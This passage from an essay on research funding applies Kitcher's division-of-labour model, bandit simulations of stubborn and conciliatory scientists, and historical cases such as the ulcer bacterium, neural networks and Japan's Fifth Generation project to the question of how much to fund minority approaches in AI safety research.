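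Without a funder, scientists in this model would not produce the hedge. If the 100 units are 100 scientists competing for a prize on Kitcher's terms, and all of them work on the favourite, each has a 0.771/100 chance of winning, or 0.0077. Someone who switched alone to the minority approach would have a chance of 0.2 × (1 − e^(−1/30)), or 0.0066, so nobody switches. Kitcher's selfish chemists divide themselves well only when a few people can make real progress, which isn't possible in this example.

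The example also depends on developers building only one of the architectures. If they build both, and a disaster with either would be equally bad, the funder needs both research efforts to succeed, and the best split is 50 and 50.

### Other people's money

There are usually other funders, so the important figure is the total that everyone spends on each approach. At credences of 0.8 and 0.2, total spending on the favoured approach should exceed total spending on the other by 41.6 units.

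Suppose others have already put 40 units into the minority approach and nothing into the favourite. The funder then needs a − (b + 40) = 41.6, with a + b = 100 as before. That gives a = 90.8 and b = 9.2, so the funder should add about 9 units to the minority approach instead of 29. If others have put in 60, the same equations give b = −0.8. The funder can't withdraw money, so it should add nothing to the minority approach whenever others have put in 58.4 units or more.

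Other funders' spending on the favourite has the opposite effect. If they have already spent 100 units on the favourite and nothing on the minority approach, the funder needs (a + 100) − b = 41.6. It should spend 21 units on the favourite and 79 on the minority approach, even though it still thinks the favourite is four times as likely to win.

The calculation can also start from a field's existing split and find the credence that would justify it. If a field spends 90 of its 100 units on the favourite, that split is optimal for a funder whose credence in the favourite is about 0.935. A less confident funder would do better to give the next grant to the minority approach. Byrnes estimates that AGI safety researchers are split roughly 90 to 10 between language models and everything else, although the minority do not all work on the same rival approach.

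The funder should count only money that pays for the same kind of research. Private investment in building a rival architecture counts only to the extent that the company spends it on safety research. The funder also has to guess how others will react. If another donor responds to a 9-unit grant by withdrawing 9 units, the minority approach gains nothing.

### Shared results and minimum team sizes

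The model has so far assumed that research on one architecture is useless for the other. Suppose instead that each unit spent on one also helps the other as much as half a unit spent on it directly. Moving a unit between them then makes less difference, so a − b has to double to 83.2, and the minority share falls from 29 to about 8. Once 58% of the value carries over, the whole budget should go to the favourite.

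The best split depends greatly on which approach's results carry over to the other. If half the value of work on the favourite carries over to the minority approach but nothing carries back, the minority approach should get no money of its own. If instead half the value of work on the minority approach carries over to the favourite, the minority share rises to about 53, because that money is useful whichever architecture developers build.

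A dissenting researcher who applies for a grant should therefore explain what the work would contribute if the favoured approach wins. Byrnes's research would be in the best possible position for a minority approach if it helps with language models but research on language models does not help with the agents he studies.

A minimum team size can make a small hedge useless. Suppose the minority approach needs 20 units for equipment and training before it produces anything, while the favourite's start-up costs are already covered. The funder should then give the minority approach 39 units instead of 29, which makes the chance of success 0.789, only slightly better than the 0.771 from ignoring it. As the start-up cost grows, the best minority share rises to around 42 units, then drops to zero once the cost exceeds about 25 units.

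Retraining people from the dominant approach is one such cost. *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor* argues that scientists always lose something when they change methods, so a funder who wants variety should consider whom a field trains and recruits. If an approach needs 20 units to get started and a funder has only 10 to spare, it should keep its money on the favourite unless it can find partners to commit the rest at the same time.

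## Simulations of stubborn scientists

To use Kitcher's algebra, a funder has to guess how likely each approach is to succeed. Researchers don't know this in advance either, and find out by trying the approaches. Philosophers of science study this process with bandit models, simulations in which scientists repeatedly choose between methods with unknown success rates and learn from the results. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler can find out how often a machine pays only by playing it.

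In some of these simulations, communities do better when their members are stubborn, because somebody keeps testing the unpopular method. People can do that without being stubborn, so the simulations don't show that funders need to back dissenters who refuse to give up.

### One round of the model

The philosopher Kevin Zollman published an influential version of the model in 2010. A small group of scientists chooses between two methods. One succeeds in 50% of trials and the other in 49.9%, but the scientists don't know this. Each scientist's initial belief about each method is a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely the scientist thinks each possible success rate is. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape and work like a tally of past successes and failures, so the scientist's estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). Zollman drew the starting numbers at random between 0 and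 4, so the scientists disagree at first but none holds a firm view.

Each round has four steps:

1. Every scientist picks the method with the higher estimate.
2. They each run 1,000 trials of the method they picked.
3. They share the results with the colleagues they are connected to.
4. For each method, they add the successes they have seen to α and the failures to β.

The simulation runs for 10,000 rounds, and the group succeeds if everyone is then using the better method.

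Scientists can get stuck on an inferior method because they learn only about methods that somebody tests. Zollman gave the example of a lone learner who estimates that one method succeeds 25% of the time and another 75% of the time. The learner uses only the second method, and the results keep confirming that estimate, which is exactly right. The first method succeeds 80% of the time, but the learner never finds this out because they never try it.

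Colleagues can lead such a learner to switch to the better method, depending on their results. Suppose a scientist in the main model has the same two estimates, with α = 3 and β = 1 for the worse method and α = 1 and β = 3 for the better one. In the first round, the scientist gets 499 successes in 1,000 trials of the worse method and lowers the estimate for it to 502/1,004, or 0.500. If a colleague reports 505 successes in 1,000 trials of the better method, the scientist's estimate for that method rises to 506/1,004, or 0.504, and the scientist switches. If the colleague reports only 490 successes, the estimate rises to 0.489, and the scientist stays with the worse method.

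Chance typically shifts the number of successes in 1,000 trials by about 16 in either direction, while the true difference between the methods is only one success. A scientist would need about two million trials of each method before the true difference was twice as large as the random error.

A run of unlucky results can turn a whole group against the better method. Zollman found this happened more often when scientists communicated more. He compared a ring, in which each scientist hears from two neighbours, with a wheel, which adds a central scientist connected to everyone, and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. Scientists in the ring found the better method most often, and those in the complete network least often. In a ring, unlucky results reach only a few scientists at once, and the others keep testing the better method long enough for its results to improve.

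### When stubbornness helps

Zollman then tried making the scientists stubborn. Even Popper had written that progress needs a limited amount of dogmatism. Stubborn scientists in the model start with large values of α and β, as if they had already seen thousands of trials. Three scientists who start with an estimate of 0.5 but differ in stubbornness might see eight successes in 12 trials. Their estimates might then move to 0.60, 0.56 and 0.52, with the most stubborn scientist's moving least.

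Zollman gradually raised the upper limit on the starting numbers in groups of seven. With a limit of 1,000, the ring still did best. Around 3,000, the three networks did about equally well, though slightly worse than the best network at either extreme. With very high limits, such as 7,000, the complete network was by far the best.

The ranking reversed because the complete network improved while the ring got worse. Stubborn scientists who see everyone's results no longer abandon a good method after a few bad rounds, and they eventually see enough evidence to correct their mistakes. In a ring, they see too little evidence each round to do this quickly. A scientist who starts with α = 6,000 and β = 1,000 thinks that a method succeeds about 86% of the time. If the true rate is 50%, it takes about 2.5 million trials to bring that estimate within 0.001 of the truth. In a group of seven, each scientist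 sees 7,000 trials a round in a complete network but only 3,000 in a ring. Many rings of very stubborn scientists had not agreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure.

Stubbornness or poor communication alone can keep a group of scientists from settling on a theory too early, but the two together can prevent it from ever agreeing on one. A funder who backs convinced dissenters therefore has a reason to make sure they publish their results and read the majority's.

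Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor modelled a different form of stubbornness, confirmation bias, the tendency to dismiss evidence that conflicts with one's beliefs. Their scientists always accept their own results but accept a colleague's result with probability λ^t, where λ is how likely the scientist thought that result was and t is the strength of the bias. If a scientist gave a colleague's result a 5% chance, she is certain to accept it when she is unbiased (t = 0), but has a 22% chance of accepting it when t = 0.5, 5% when t = 1, and 0.25% when t = 2.

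Groups with this bias agreed on the better method more often than unbiased groups, and the effect grew with t. They also took longer, sometimes much longer. The bias did little to improve the outcome when the problem was easy because the group was large, there were many trials or the methods were clearly different.

Gabriel and O'Connor got a different result when scientists ignored any evidence they thought too unlikely. Groups could then split permanently into two camps, each ignoring the other's results. The more evidence scientists ignored, the less often the group agreed on the better method, and under the strictest rules fewer scientists ended up with the correct belief.

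Milder bias also produces opposing camps, but they eventually dissolve because everyone still accepts an unwelcome result now and then. Partway through, the two simulations look much the same. A funder watching a real dispute may likewise be unable to tell dissenters who will eventually change their minds from those who never will.

Conformity is no safer than stubbornness. Weatherall and O'Connor's *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) reports that a tendency to conform makes simulated scientific communities less successful on the whole and can permanently divide them in some networks.

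### Leaving exploration to others

Zollman's scientists never test a method they think is worse. One justification for this assumption is that each scientist would rather leave such tests to others. Everyone who sees the result of a test learns from it, but only the scientist who runs it gives up a likely success with the favoured method.

Economists call this free-riding. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analysed a game in which a risky option might produce a reward after a random delay and players learn from one another's attempts. They showed that free-riding leads to too little experimentation in every equilibrium in which players act only on their current beliefs. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had people play a game of this kind and saw behaviour consistent with free-riding, but also what they called "lonely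 pioneers". Some people may therefore explore even when they would do better to wait.

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, used the same reasoning to argue against the view that science does best when institutions leave scientists alone. In their simulation, eight scientists choose between two options. They usually pick the one with the better record but try the other with a small probability, ε. One option always yields 0. The other yields 1 on average, but individual results vary so much that it often looks worse.

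*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran this simulation at two levels of exploration. When ε was 5%, scientists in the ring earned more than those in the complete network, as in Zollman's original model. When ε was 35%, those in the complete network did better. If scientists keep testing both options anyway, the group has less need to limit communication and benefits from having more evidence. But scientists who leave exploration to others will not explore that much without encouragement. Kummerfeld and Zollman argue that institutions can help by encouraging unpopular, risky research.

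### Believing in an approach and working on it

*The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, builds a bandit model to test whether stubbornness still helps when scientists explore a little anyway. It responds to a long-running dispute about whether scientists who disagree with equally competent colleagues should move towards their colleagues' view or stand firm.

In an earlier simulation of that dispute, the philosopher Igor Douven found that scientists who ignored their colleagues' opinions got moderately close to the truth quickly, while those who averaged opinions got closer but took longer. His simulated scientists all gathered evidence in the same way, whatever they believed. Justin and colleagues thought this left out something important.

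They argue that people who defend standing firm often confuse belief (thinking an approach is the most promising) with pursuit (working on it). One common defence is that scientists who stand firm will look harder for new evidence. But scientists can keep looking for evidence about a hypothesis while suspending judgement about it.

Justin and colleagues added two steps to each round of the bandit model. After updating on the evidence, the scientists share their estimates and respond to any disagreement. Steadfast scientists ignore it. Some conciliatory scientists adopt the average of everyone's estimates, while others keep their own estimates but hold them less firmly, so new evidence changes them more.

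The scientists also follow one of three rules for choosing what to test:

- **Pursue the favourite.** They always test the method they think is better.
- **Explore a little.** They test the favourite but try the other method with a probability of 0.005 each round.
- **Wait before switching.** They stay with their current method until the other has looked better for ten rounds.

Justin and colleagues tested 240 combinations of settings and simulated each one 1,000 times. The groups had between three and 12 members, and each member heard from all the others. One method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. Each scientist ran 1,000 trials a round for 10,000 rounds. The starting values of α and β lay between 1 and 250, high enough to create some initial disagreement but too low to keep a group divided for the whole simulation.

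When every scientist tested the method they thought best, steadfast groups did significantly better than conciliatory ones. Scientists who average their estimates after every round always agree, so they all test the same method, and a few misleading results can turn the whole group away from the better one. Scientists who responded to disagreement only by becoming less confident also ended up agreeing too quickly, because each new result changed their estimates so much.

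When the scientists explored a little, this advantage disappeared, and conciliatory groups did as well as steadfast ones. At an exploration rate of 0.005, somebody in a group of ten who agree on a favourite tries the other method only about once every 20 rounds. Over the whole simulation, that still produces about 500,000 trials of a method the group would otherwise have abandoned. Steadfast groups still had room to do better, since groups of most sizes sometimes settled on the wrong method.

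Both steadfast and conciliatory groups did better when they waited before switching than when they just pursued their favourite. With a wait of ten rounds, the steadfast groups still did better than the conciliatory ones. When Justin and colleagues extended the wait to 50 rounds, steadfast groups of ten succeeded in 95.7% of runs and conciliatory groups in 93.1%. Longer waits reduced the difference further.

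These results suggest that a funder can get most or all of the benefit of stubbornness by paying researchers to pursue an approach, whether or not they believe in it. A researcher who thinks language models will probably win can still accept a grant to test world models, report the results honestly and leave when the grant ends.

In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) advise against encouraging stubbornness itself, because people's psychology is hard to change and too much stubbornness can divide a field. Stubborn scientists can also damage public trust by continuing to contradict a consensus. Companies can benefit from lasting disagreement too. Wu and O'Connor cite the tobacco industry, which paid for research on asbestos to cast doubt on smoking as a main cause of lung disease.

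However, the simulations treat 1,000 trials by a sceptic as equal to 1,000 trials by a believer, which may not be true in real research. The philosopher P. D. Magnus has suggested that scientists who stay agnostic might not pursue their programmes vigorously enough. A sceptic might run the obvious experiments on a world model and stop when they fail, while a believer might spend another year finding out why. Šešelja has replied that only empirical research can show how conviction affects scientists' work. Until that research exists, a funder has no strong reason to prefer believers or sceptics, as long as applicants can say what result would change their minds.

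### How far the results extend

Zollman's result about communication holds only under a narrow range of conditions. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated his simulations with other settings, running each at least 10,000 times. With ten scientists running 1,000 trials a round, raising the better method's success rate from 50.1% to 51% reduced the ring's advantage over the complete network to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage.

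The accuracy advantage of limited communication also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 50.1%, scientists in the ring always found the better method, while those in the complete network found it 99.12% of the time. Agreement took an average of 1,977 rounds in the ring and 20 in the complete network. Limited communication improved accuracy noticeably only when there were few scientists, few trials per round and little difference between the methods.

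Rosenstock and colleagues tested poor communication, not stubbornness. They suggest stubborn or exploratory scientists as a better remedy than poor communication, because such scientists can keep testing both methods while using all the available evidence. They also consider the need for transient diversity one of the more robust findings in this literature. But stubbornness has a similar limitation, since Gabriel and O'Connor found that confirmation bias helped little when the problem was easy.

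In these simulations, diversity is most useful when the methods are almost equally good, which is also when choosing the wrong one does the least harm. A group that settles on the worse method in Zollman's model loses one success in every thousand trials. That loss matters only if the field will use the method a great many times or if each failure is very harmful. In AI safety a single failure might be catastrophic, so a difference too small to detect in a few thousand trials could still be important.

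Stubborn scientists also have to be able to change their minds eventually. Those in Zollman's model can, because enough evidence will outweigh any starting belief. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner found that a permanently biased person who tries to win the others over can prevent the group from ever agreeing. Rosenstock and colleagues note that well-connected groups cope better with this kind of bias than poorly connected ones, the opposite of Zollman's original finding. Scientists who hear from many honest colleagues have more evidence to set against the biased results.

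None of these simulations shows how many stubborn scientists a field needs, because none varies the size of a stubborn minority within an otherwise flexible group. Zollman raised the limit on starting beliefs for everyone. Gabriel and O'Connor gave every member of a group the same bias, and Justin and colleagues compared groups in which everybody followed the same rules. The results therefore cannot show whether one dissenter in 20 would be enough to protect a field in which everyone else follows the crowd, or whether the field would need one in three.

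A funder also can't work out the right mixture by studying individual researchers. In *Wisdom of the Crowds vs. Groupthink*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010) found that for many common learning strategies, performance in isolation is essentially unrelated to performance in a network. A strategy that works badly for a lone scientist may work well in a group, and vice versa.

Experiments with people provide some check on the models. Zollman (2025) describes two ways to use them. Researchers can test a model's assumptions, for example by seeing whether people average their opinions with others'. They can also test its predictions about whole groups, such as which network will do best.

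Experiments on communication have produced conflicting results. Winter Mason and colleagues found in 2008 that less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches, but in 2012 Mason and Duncan Watts found that poor connections were generally a disadvantage. Stubbornness is even harder to test because, as Gabriel and O'Connor point out, an experimenter cannot easily assemble one group with confirmation bias and another without it.

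### Applying the models to AI safety

Nobody built these models with AI safety in mind. The field resembles the difficult cases in which diversity helps most, in that few people work on any one safety agenda and their experiments often give noisy results. But several of the models' assumptions fit AI safety badly, and some of these overstate the value of diversity while others understate it.

Scientists in a bandit model can see whether each trial succeeded. In AI safety, more trials on current models may not show whether a method will work on a more capable system. The field could therefore test several approaches thoroughly, agree on the one with the best record and still be wrong.

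Researchers may also disagree about what a result means. One might take an AI model's good behaviour in a test as evidence that its training worked, while another might think the model had recognised the test. Matteo Michelini, Šešelja and colleagues use a bandit model to argue that scientists who share all their evidence can still become polarised if they disagree about how much each result proves. In that case, funding tests whose results both sides would accept may do more good than funding more research on rival approaches.

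The success rates in these models are also fixed. In AI, an approach usually improves as people spend time and money on it, so a neglected one may perform badly only because it is neglected. The tiny exploration rate in *The Mix Matters* is therefore a poor guide to budgets. If a field spent half a percent of its effort on occasional experiments with neurosymbolic systems, it would mostly learn how undeveloped systems perform.

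A long grant is better compared to the scientists who wait before switching, because it keeps a team working on an approach after a rival has started to look better. In the simulations, steadfast belief kept a small advantage when scientists waited, but the advantage shrank as the wait grew longer. A long enough funding commitment may therefore provide most of the benefit of steadfast belief.

In Daniel Frey and Šešelja's version of Zollman's model, the difference between the two methods grew as scientists refined them, which made the better method easier to identify. The scientists always found it eventually, and only the time they needed varied. This is less reassuring for AI safety, because the field may have to choose before the difference becomes clear. If a round of research takes three months, a decade contains 40 rounds. That would be enough for the complete network of 100 scientists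 to agree, but the ring would need nearly 2,000.

The two methods in the models are also separate, so scientists learn nothing about one by testing the other. But AI approaches share parts such as transformers, and when results from one approach also apply to another, that can reduce the need to hedge, as in the example of the 100-unit budget.

But shared parts can also be a reason for more diversity. Wu and O'Connor imagine a drug that doctors stop studying because it is worse than the standard treatment, although it would have been extremely effective in combination with another therapy. Similarly, a symbolic planner might be a poor basis for an AI system but a useful way to check a language model's plans. The planner would then be worth studying even after everyone had correctly concluded that it was inferior by itself. A bandit model cannot represent this possibility, or the invention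 of a new approach.

Jingyi Wu has modelled communities in which a small group reads everyone else's results but keeps its own private. The others see less evidence, so they spend longer testing unpromising methods. The secretive group learns from these tests and reaches the truth more often than the others do. If AI companies behave this way, they will benefit from publicly funded work on dissenting approaches while outside researchers learn less from them. Such work can still be worth funding for safety, since a company that learns of a better safety method may use it. But outsiders could keep working on an approach that a company has already found to fail.

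Finally, the only downside of a trial in a bandit model is that another option might have been more likely to succeed, but real trials can do harm. Under a rule in medical research called equipoise, doctors may enrol patients in a trial only if they are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. This limits how far medicine can test treatments that almost everyone expects to be worse. Justin and colleagues also mention fields such as experimental physics, where equipment costs so much that scientists cannot casually try the less favoured option.

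Most safety experiments on existing models carry little risk, but building a powerful system with a new architecture to see whether it is safe could carry a lot, especially if Marblestone is right that brain-like AI might be dangerous. People outside the experiment would share that risk without agreeing to it. Relying on an unpopular safety method in a system that millions of people use would also endanger them if the majority's doubts were right. The argument for exploration is therefore strongest for research on small or contained systems, where a failed trial wastes money but hurts no one.

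## Historical cases of dissent that won and dissent that lost

Zollman used the history of peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, to introduce his model of scientists who share too much information. A funder can learn things from real cases that no simulation includes, such as who paid for the unpopular work and how much it cost. But people simplify these stories when they retell them, and they have badly oversimplified the ulcer story.

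### Peptic ulcers

By the 1950s most doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid, often combined with stress or an "ulcer type" of personality. They had good evidence for the role of acid. From 1943 surgeons treated ulcers with some success by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Later treatments that neutralised or suppressed acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, according to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped treatment.

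The American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer carried out the 1954 study that supposedly ended research on the bacterial theory. He examined stomach tissue from more than 1,100 people, found no bacteria living there and dismissed earlier sightings as contamination. He did not use the silver stain that makes these bacteria easy to see, although a 1940 paper he cited had stressed its importance.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether anyone was still working on the bacterial theory when Palmer published. They searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers, published from 1943 to 1953. The letters "acid" appeared in 145 of them, while only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those only listed it among others. The search covered only English-language papers, and they could not obtain about a tenth of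 the ones they wanted, but the imbalance is so large that these gaps probably don't matter much.

Researchers had apparently given up on bacteria as a cause of ulcers before Palmer, partly because earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong ones. Edward Rosenow thought streptococci spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to remove the source. Others could not reproduce his results. The field did abandon a correct theory, but the wide spread of one misleading study, which Zollman blamed, was probably not the reason. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, also doubt that his model explains the case.

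More money for the bacterial theory of ulcers in the 1950s might have achieved little. Doctors had no simple, safe way to take stomach samples from living patients until flexible endoscopes became common in the late 1970s. The bacterium is also hard to grow. In Perth, Australia, laboratory staff threw away the first 34 cultures after two days without growth. The 35th stayed in the incubator for five days over Easter 1982, and colonies appeared. Science-Based Medicine doubts that anyone could have grown the bacterium much earlier.

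The two doctors behind those cultures were Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital who had noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples, and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician who needed a research project. They were not holdouts for an old theory. Marshall told Swan (2008), in *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*, that they had not been looking for the cause of ulcers and had hoped for a nice little paper about a new bacterium.

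Hardly anyone paid for the work at first. In his Nobel autobiography, *Barry J. Marshall*, Marshall describes himself as "officially unfunded" at Fremantle Hospital, which covered his costs in 1983 and 1984. He got a little money from companies that made antibiotics. The RPH Research Foundation, a hospital charity, says in *Nobel Laureate Professor Barry Marshall AC* that it also gave both men seed funding, but not how much. At the end of 1984, Australia's medical research council agreed to fund a trial. Procter & Gamble, which sold a stomach medicine containing bismuth, later paid for a fellowship in the United States.

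Marshall told Swan that applying for a grant could delay a project by 18 months, whereas without one he could start the next week if colleagues did him favours. He had a salary, access to patients and bosses who did not mind the extra work. A funder could offer a dissenter similar conditions by paying for free time and laboratory access without asking for a detailed plan.

The early evidence was mixed. Marshall and Warren's *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984) reported bacteria in 58 of 100 patients, including almost all of those with ulcers. Rollason, Stone and Rhodes's *Spiral organisms in endoscopic biopsies of the human stomach* (1984) found spiral bacteria in 42% of 310 samples and linked them to gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, but not to ulcers. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and fell ill with gastritis but did not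 get an ulcer, so sceptics could still argue that the bacteria merely settled in stomachs that already had ulcers.

Several American critics set out to disprove the theory and ended up leading research on it. By Marshall's account, the matter was settled by an Austrian trial in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting antibiotics. In 1994, 11 years after the first published reports from Perth, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcers caused by the bacterium.

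### Neural networks

Neural networks fell out of favour twice before they came to dominate AI. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, with US Navy funding, developed the perceptron, a simple network that learns to classify inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. When it makes a mistake, a learning rule adjusts the weights.

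In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such devices cannot do. "Exclusive or" shows the kind of limit involved. The device should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, this requires

t ≥ 0, w₁ > t, w₂ > t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The middle two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

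A network with an extra layer between input and output can solve the problem, but at the time nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be fruitless, but they did not prove it. Mikel Olazaran, in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), argues that AI researchers nevertheless came to treat the proofs as showing that the whole approach had failed. He attributes this largely to the rise of symbolic AI (systems built from explicit symbols and rules), whose supporters were gaining control of money and institutions.

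Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to an error. Interest fell again in the 1990s. Many researchers reasonably preferred support vector machines, because they had a firmer mathematical basis and often did as well or better on the small datasets of the time.

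Hinton continued working on neural networks in Toronto, as did Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland. Yann LeCun developed networks at Bell Labs that banks used to read cheques, so the technology also had paying customers while it was unpopular.

Hinton's research was funded mostly by ordinary grants. In 1982 a private charity, the System Development Foundation, gave him $462,011 for three years. After he moved to Canada in 1987, the national research council gave him a basic operating grant of C$36,000 a year, which had risen to C$82,500 by 1996. The grants he won from 1990 to 1997, alone or with colleagues, came to about C$3 million, not including his university salary.

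The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) often gets the credit for saving the field. According to the institute's own account, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), it supported Hinton from 1987 and in 2004 launched a programme under his leadership, with Bengio and LeCun among the early members. CIFAR gave Hinton C$10,000 to prepare the proposal and then C$2.5 million for five years, or C$500,000 a year for a group spread across several countries. It renewed the programme for the same amount in 2009. The members met at workshops, usually twice a year, and from 2005 ran a summer school, which began with 28 students.

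Most of CIFAR's money for such programmes comes from Canadian governments, along with private donors, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. CIFAR funds programmes for five years at a time and renews most of them at least once. For researchers who often had papers rejected, a long commitment and regular contact with peers may have mattered as much as the amount of money.

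Britain's Gatsby Foundation was a larger funder than CIFAR. In 1998 it committed £10 million over ten years to a London research unit that Hinton set up and led until 2001. The unit studied the brain and machine learning more broadly, so only part of this money went to neural networks. Even so, the popular story that the field survived on a few hundred thousand dollars a year is too simple. We also can't know what would have happened without CIFAR. Schmidhuber's group, which did not depend on it, was winning image-recognition contests by 2011.

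A public contest changed most people's minds about neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered one in the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. Their network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years almost everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

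### Japan's Fifth Generation

Thirty years earlier, the Japanese government had bet far more on a different minority approach. Most computer makers in 1982 built machines that carried out one instruction after another, and they relied on better chips to make each generation faster. Decades of steady improvement supported this strategy. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up an institute under Kazuhiro Fuchi to build computers in which many processors would draw logical inferences at the same time.

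The programming languages for these machines grew out of Prolog, which European researchers had developed in the early 1970s. A Prolog programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. For example, given a list of each person's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find everyone's grandparents. Prolog had loyal supporters, but even in symbolic AI many researchers, especially Americans, preferred Lisp.

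Japan's government spent more than ¥50 billion (roughly $400 million) over about a decade, and the country's big electronics companies lent engineers. This alarmed other governments. Britain started the £350 million Alvey Programme in 1983, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a computing programme that eventually cost about $1 billion. Heavy spending on a neglected approach can therefore reduce diversity elsewhere if rivals hurry to copy it.

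Fuchi's institute built parallel machines with hundreds of processors, and the software to run them. But ordinary workstations had improved so fast that few customers had a reason to buy special hardware and learn an unfamiliar language. People also still had to write down what the computer needed to know, a harder problem that faster inference did little to solve. In 1992 the ministry offered the software for free, and the institute later adapted it for ordinary computers.

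The project is a poor test of logic programming because Fuchi's team combined an unusual language with parallel processing and custom-built machines. Its failure does not show which choice was wrong. Parallel processing later succeeded in the chips that train neural networks. The ministry would have learned more by testing the ideas separately, and it could have done so for much less money.

### The hardware lottery

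Neural networks won in 2012 partly because video game players had paid for the development of graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips perform many simple calculations at once, and neural networks need the same calculations that games do. Krizhevsky trained the network on two GPUs.

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. She argues that neural networks lost for decades because ordinary processors were bad at running them. She notes that a 2012 project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, while one a year later did the same job with two cores and four GPUs.

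The lottery can reinforce itself because once an approach becomes popular, chip makers design for it, which makes the alternatives look even slower. Hooker's examples include capsule networks, which Hinton promoted as an improvement on standard image-recognition networks. Their operations fit poorly on chips built to multiply large grids of numbers, so researchers found them hard to test at scale. Hooker wants funders to make it cheaper and quicker to try ideas on new hardware.

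Fuchi's institute built its own machines to avoid depending on existing hardware, but it still lost because general-purpose chips improved faster than a single project could improve its own. Supporters of almost any failed approach can blame the hardware, so a funder can ask them which operation is slow, how much a suitable chip would speed it up, and whether a small version already does something that the leading approach cannot. If they have good answers, paying an engineer to write efficient software for existing chips may be a sensible first grant.

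The lottery also makes the long neglect of neural networks look less harmful. If the necessary chips and data did not exist before the 2000s, many more researchers in the 1970s might have made little difference. The people who kept working on neural networks became valuable when the chips and data arrived, because they already knew how to train them. Nvidia made its GPUs easy to program for general purposes in 2007, and the ImageNet result followed only five years later.

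### The dissenters nobody remembers

Nobody can work out from cases like these how often dissent succeeds, because people remember the dissenters who won. Suppose 100 unpopular programmes start and five succeed. If historians write about all five successes and five of the failures, their readers will see a success rate of 50% when the real one is 5%. The Fifth Generation failed but is remembered because it was so big, whereas most failed dissenters stop getting grants and nobody writes about them.

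The ulcer case shows how hard it is to pick winners in advance. From 1958 John Lykoudis, a family doctor in Greece, treated ulcer patients with a mixture of antibiotics. He claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 people, but he kept no proper record of outcomes and could not say which microbe he was killing. A medical journal rejected his paper, and the Athens Medical Association fined him. In 1967 he asked the health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would get his treatment and 50 the usual one, but the authorities refused. He died in 1980, just before Marshall and Warren began their work.

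Science-Based Medicine points out that Lykoudis looked just like a quack, and compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with an unorthodox regimen. Gonzalez also relied on testimonials, fought with regulators and begged for a trial, and he did get one, with US government money. John Chabot and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients with pancreatic cancer who chose his regimen lived for a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy.

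A foundation in the 1960s could have paid for the trial Lykoudis wanted without first deciding whether he was right. A trial with 100 patients and an existing treatment for comparison would have been cheap, and it might have brought antibiotics into use for ulcers decades earlier. But a foundation with that policy would also have received requests from many people like Gonzalez, and some of those trials would have harmed patients. Judging the policy would require counting all the requests, including those that produced nothing useful.

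Individual cases are better evidence about costs and obstacles. Ten years of CIFAR's programme cost C$5 million, while the Fifth Generation cost nearly a hundred times as much. Keeping a group of researchers together can therefore cost far less than building the technology they believe in, and a funder could afford many failed groups for the price of one Fifth Generation. Small grants may still not be the better investment, since nobody has counted the small groups that met twice a year for a decade and achieved nothing. The comparison also applies only to approaches that can continue on a small scale, which neural networks could do partly because other people were paying to develop GPUs.

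### What happens when a star scientist dies

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by choosing which fields to study before looking at how the newcomers did. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin did this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). The title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

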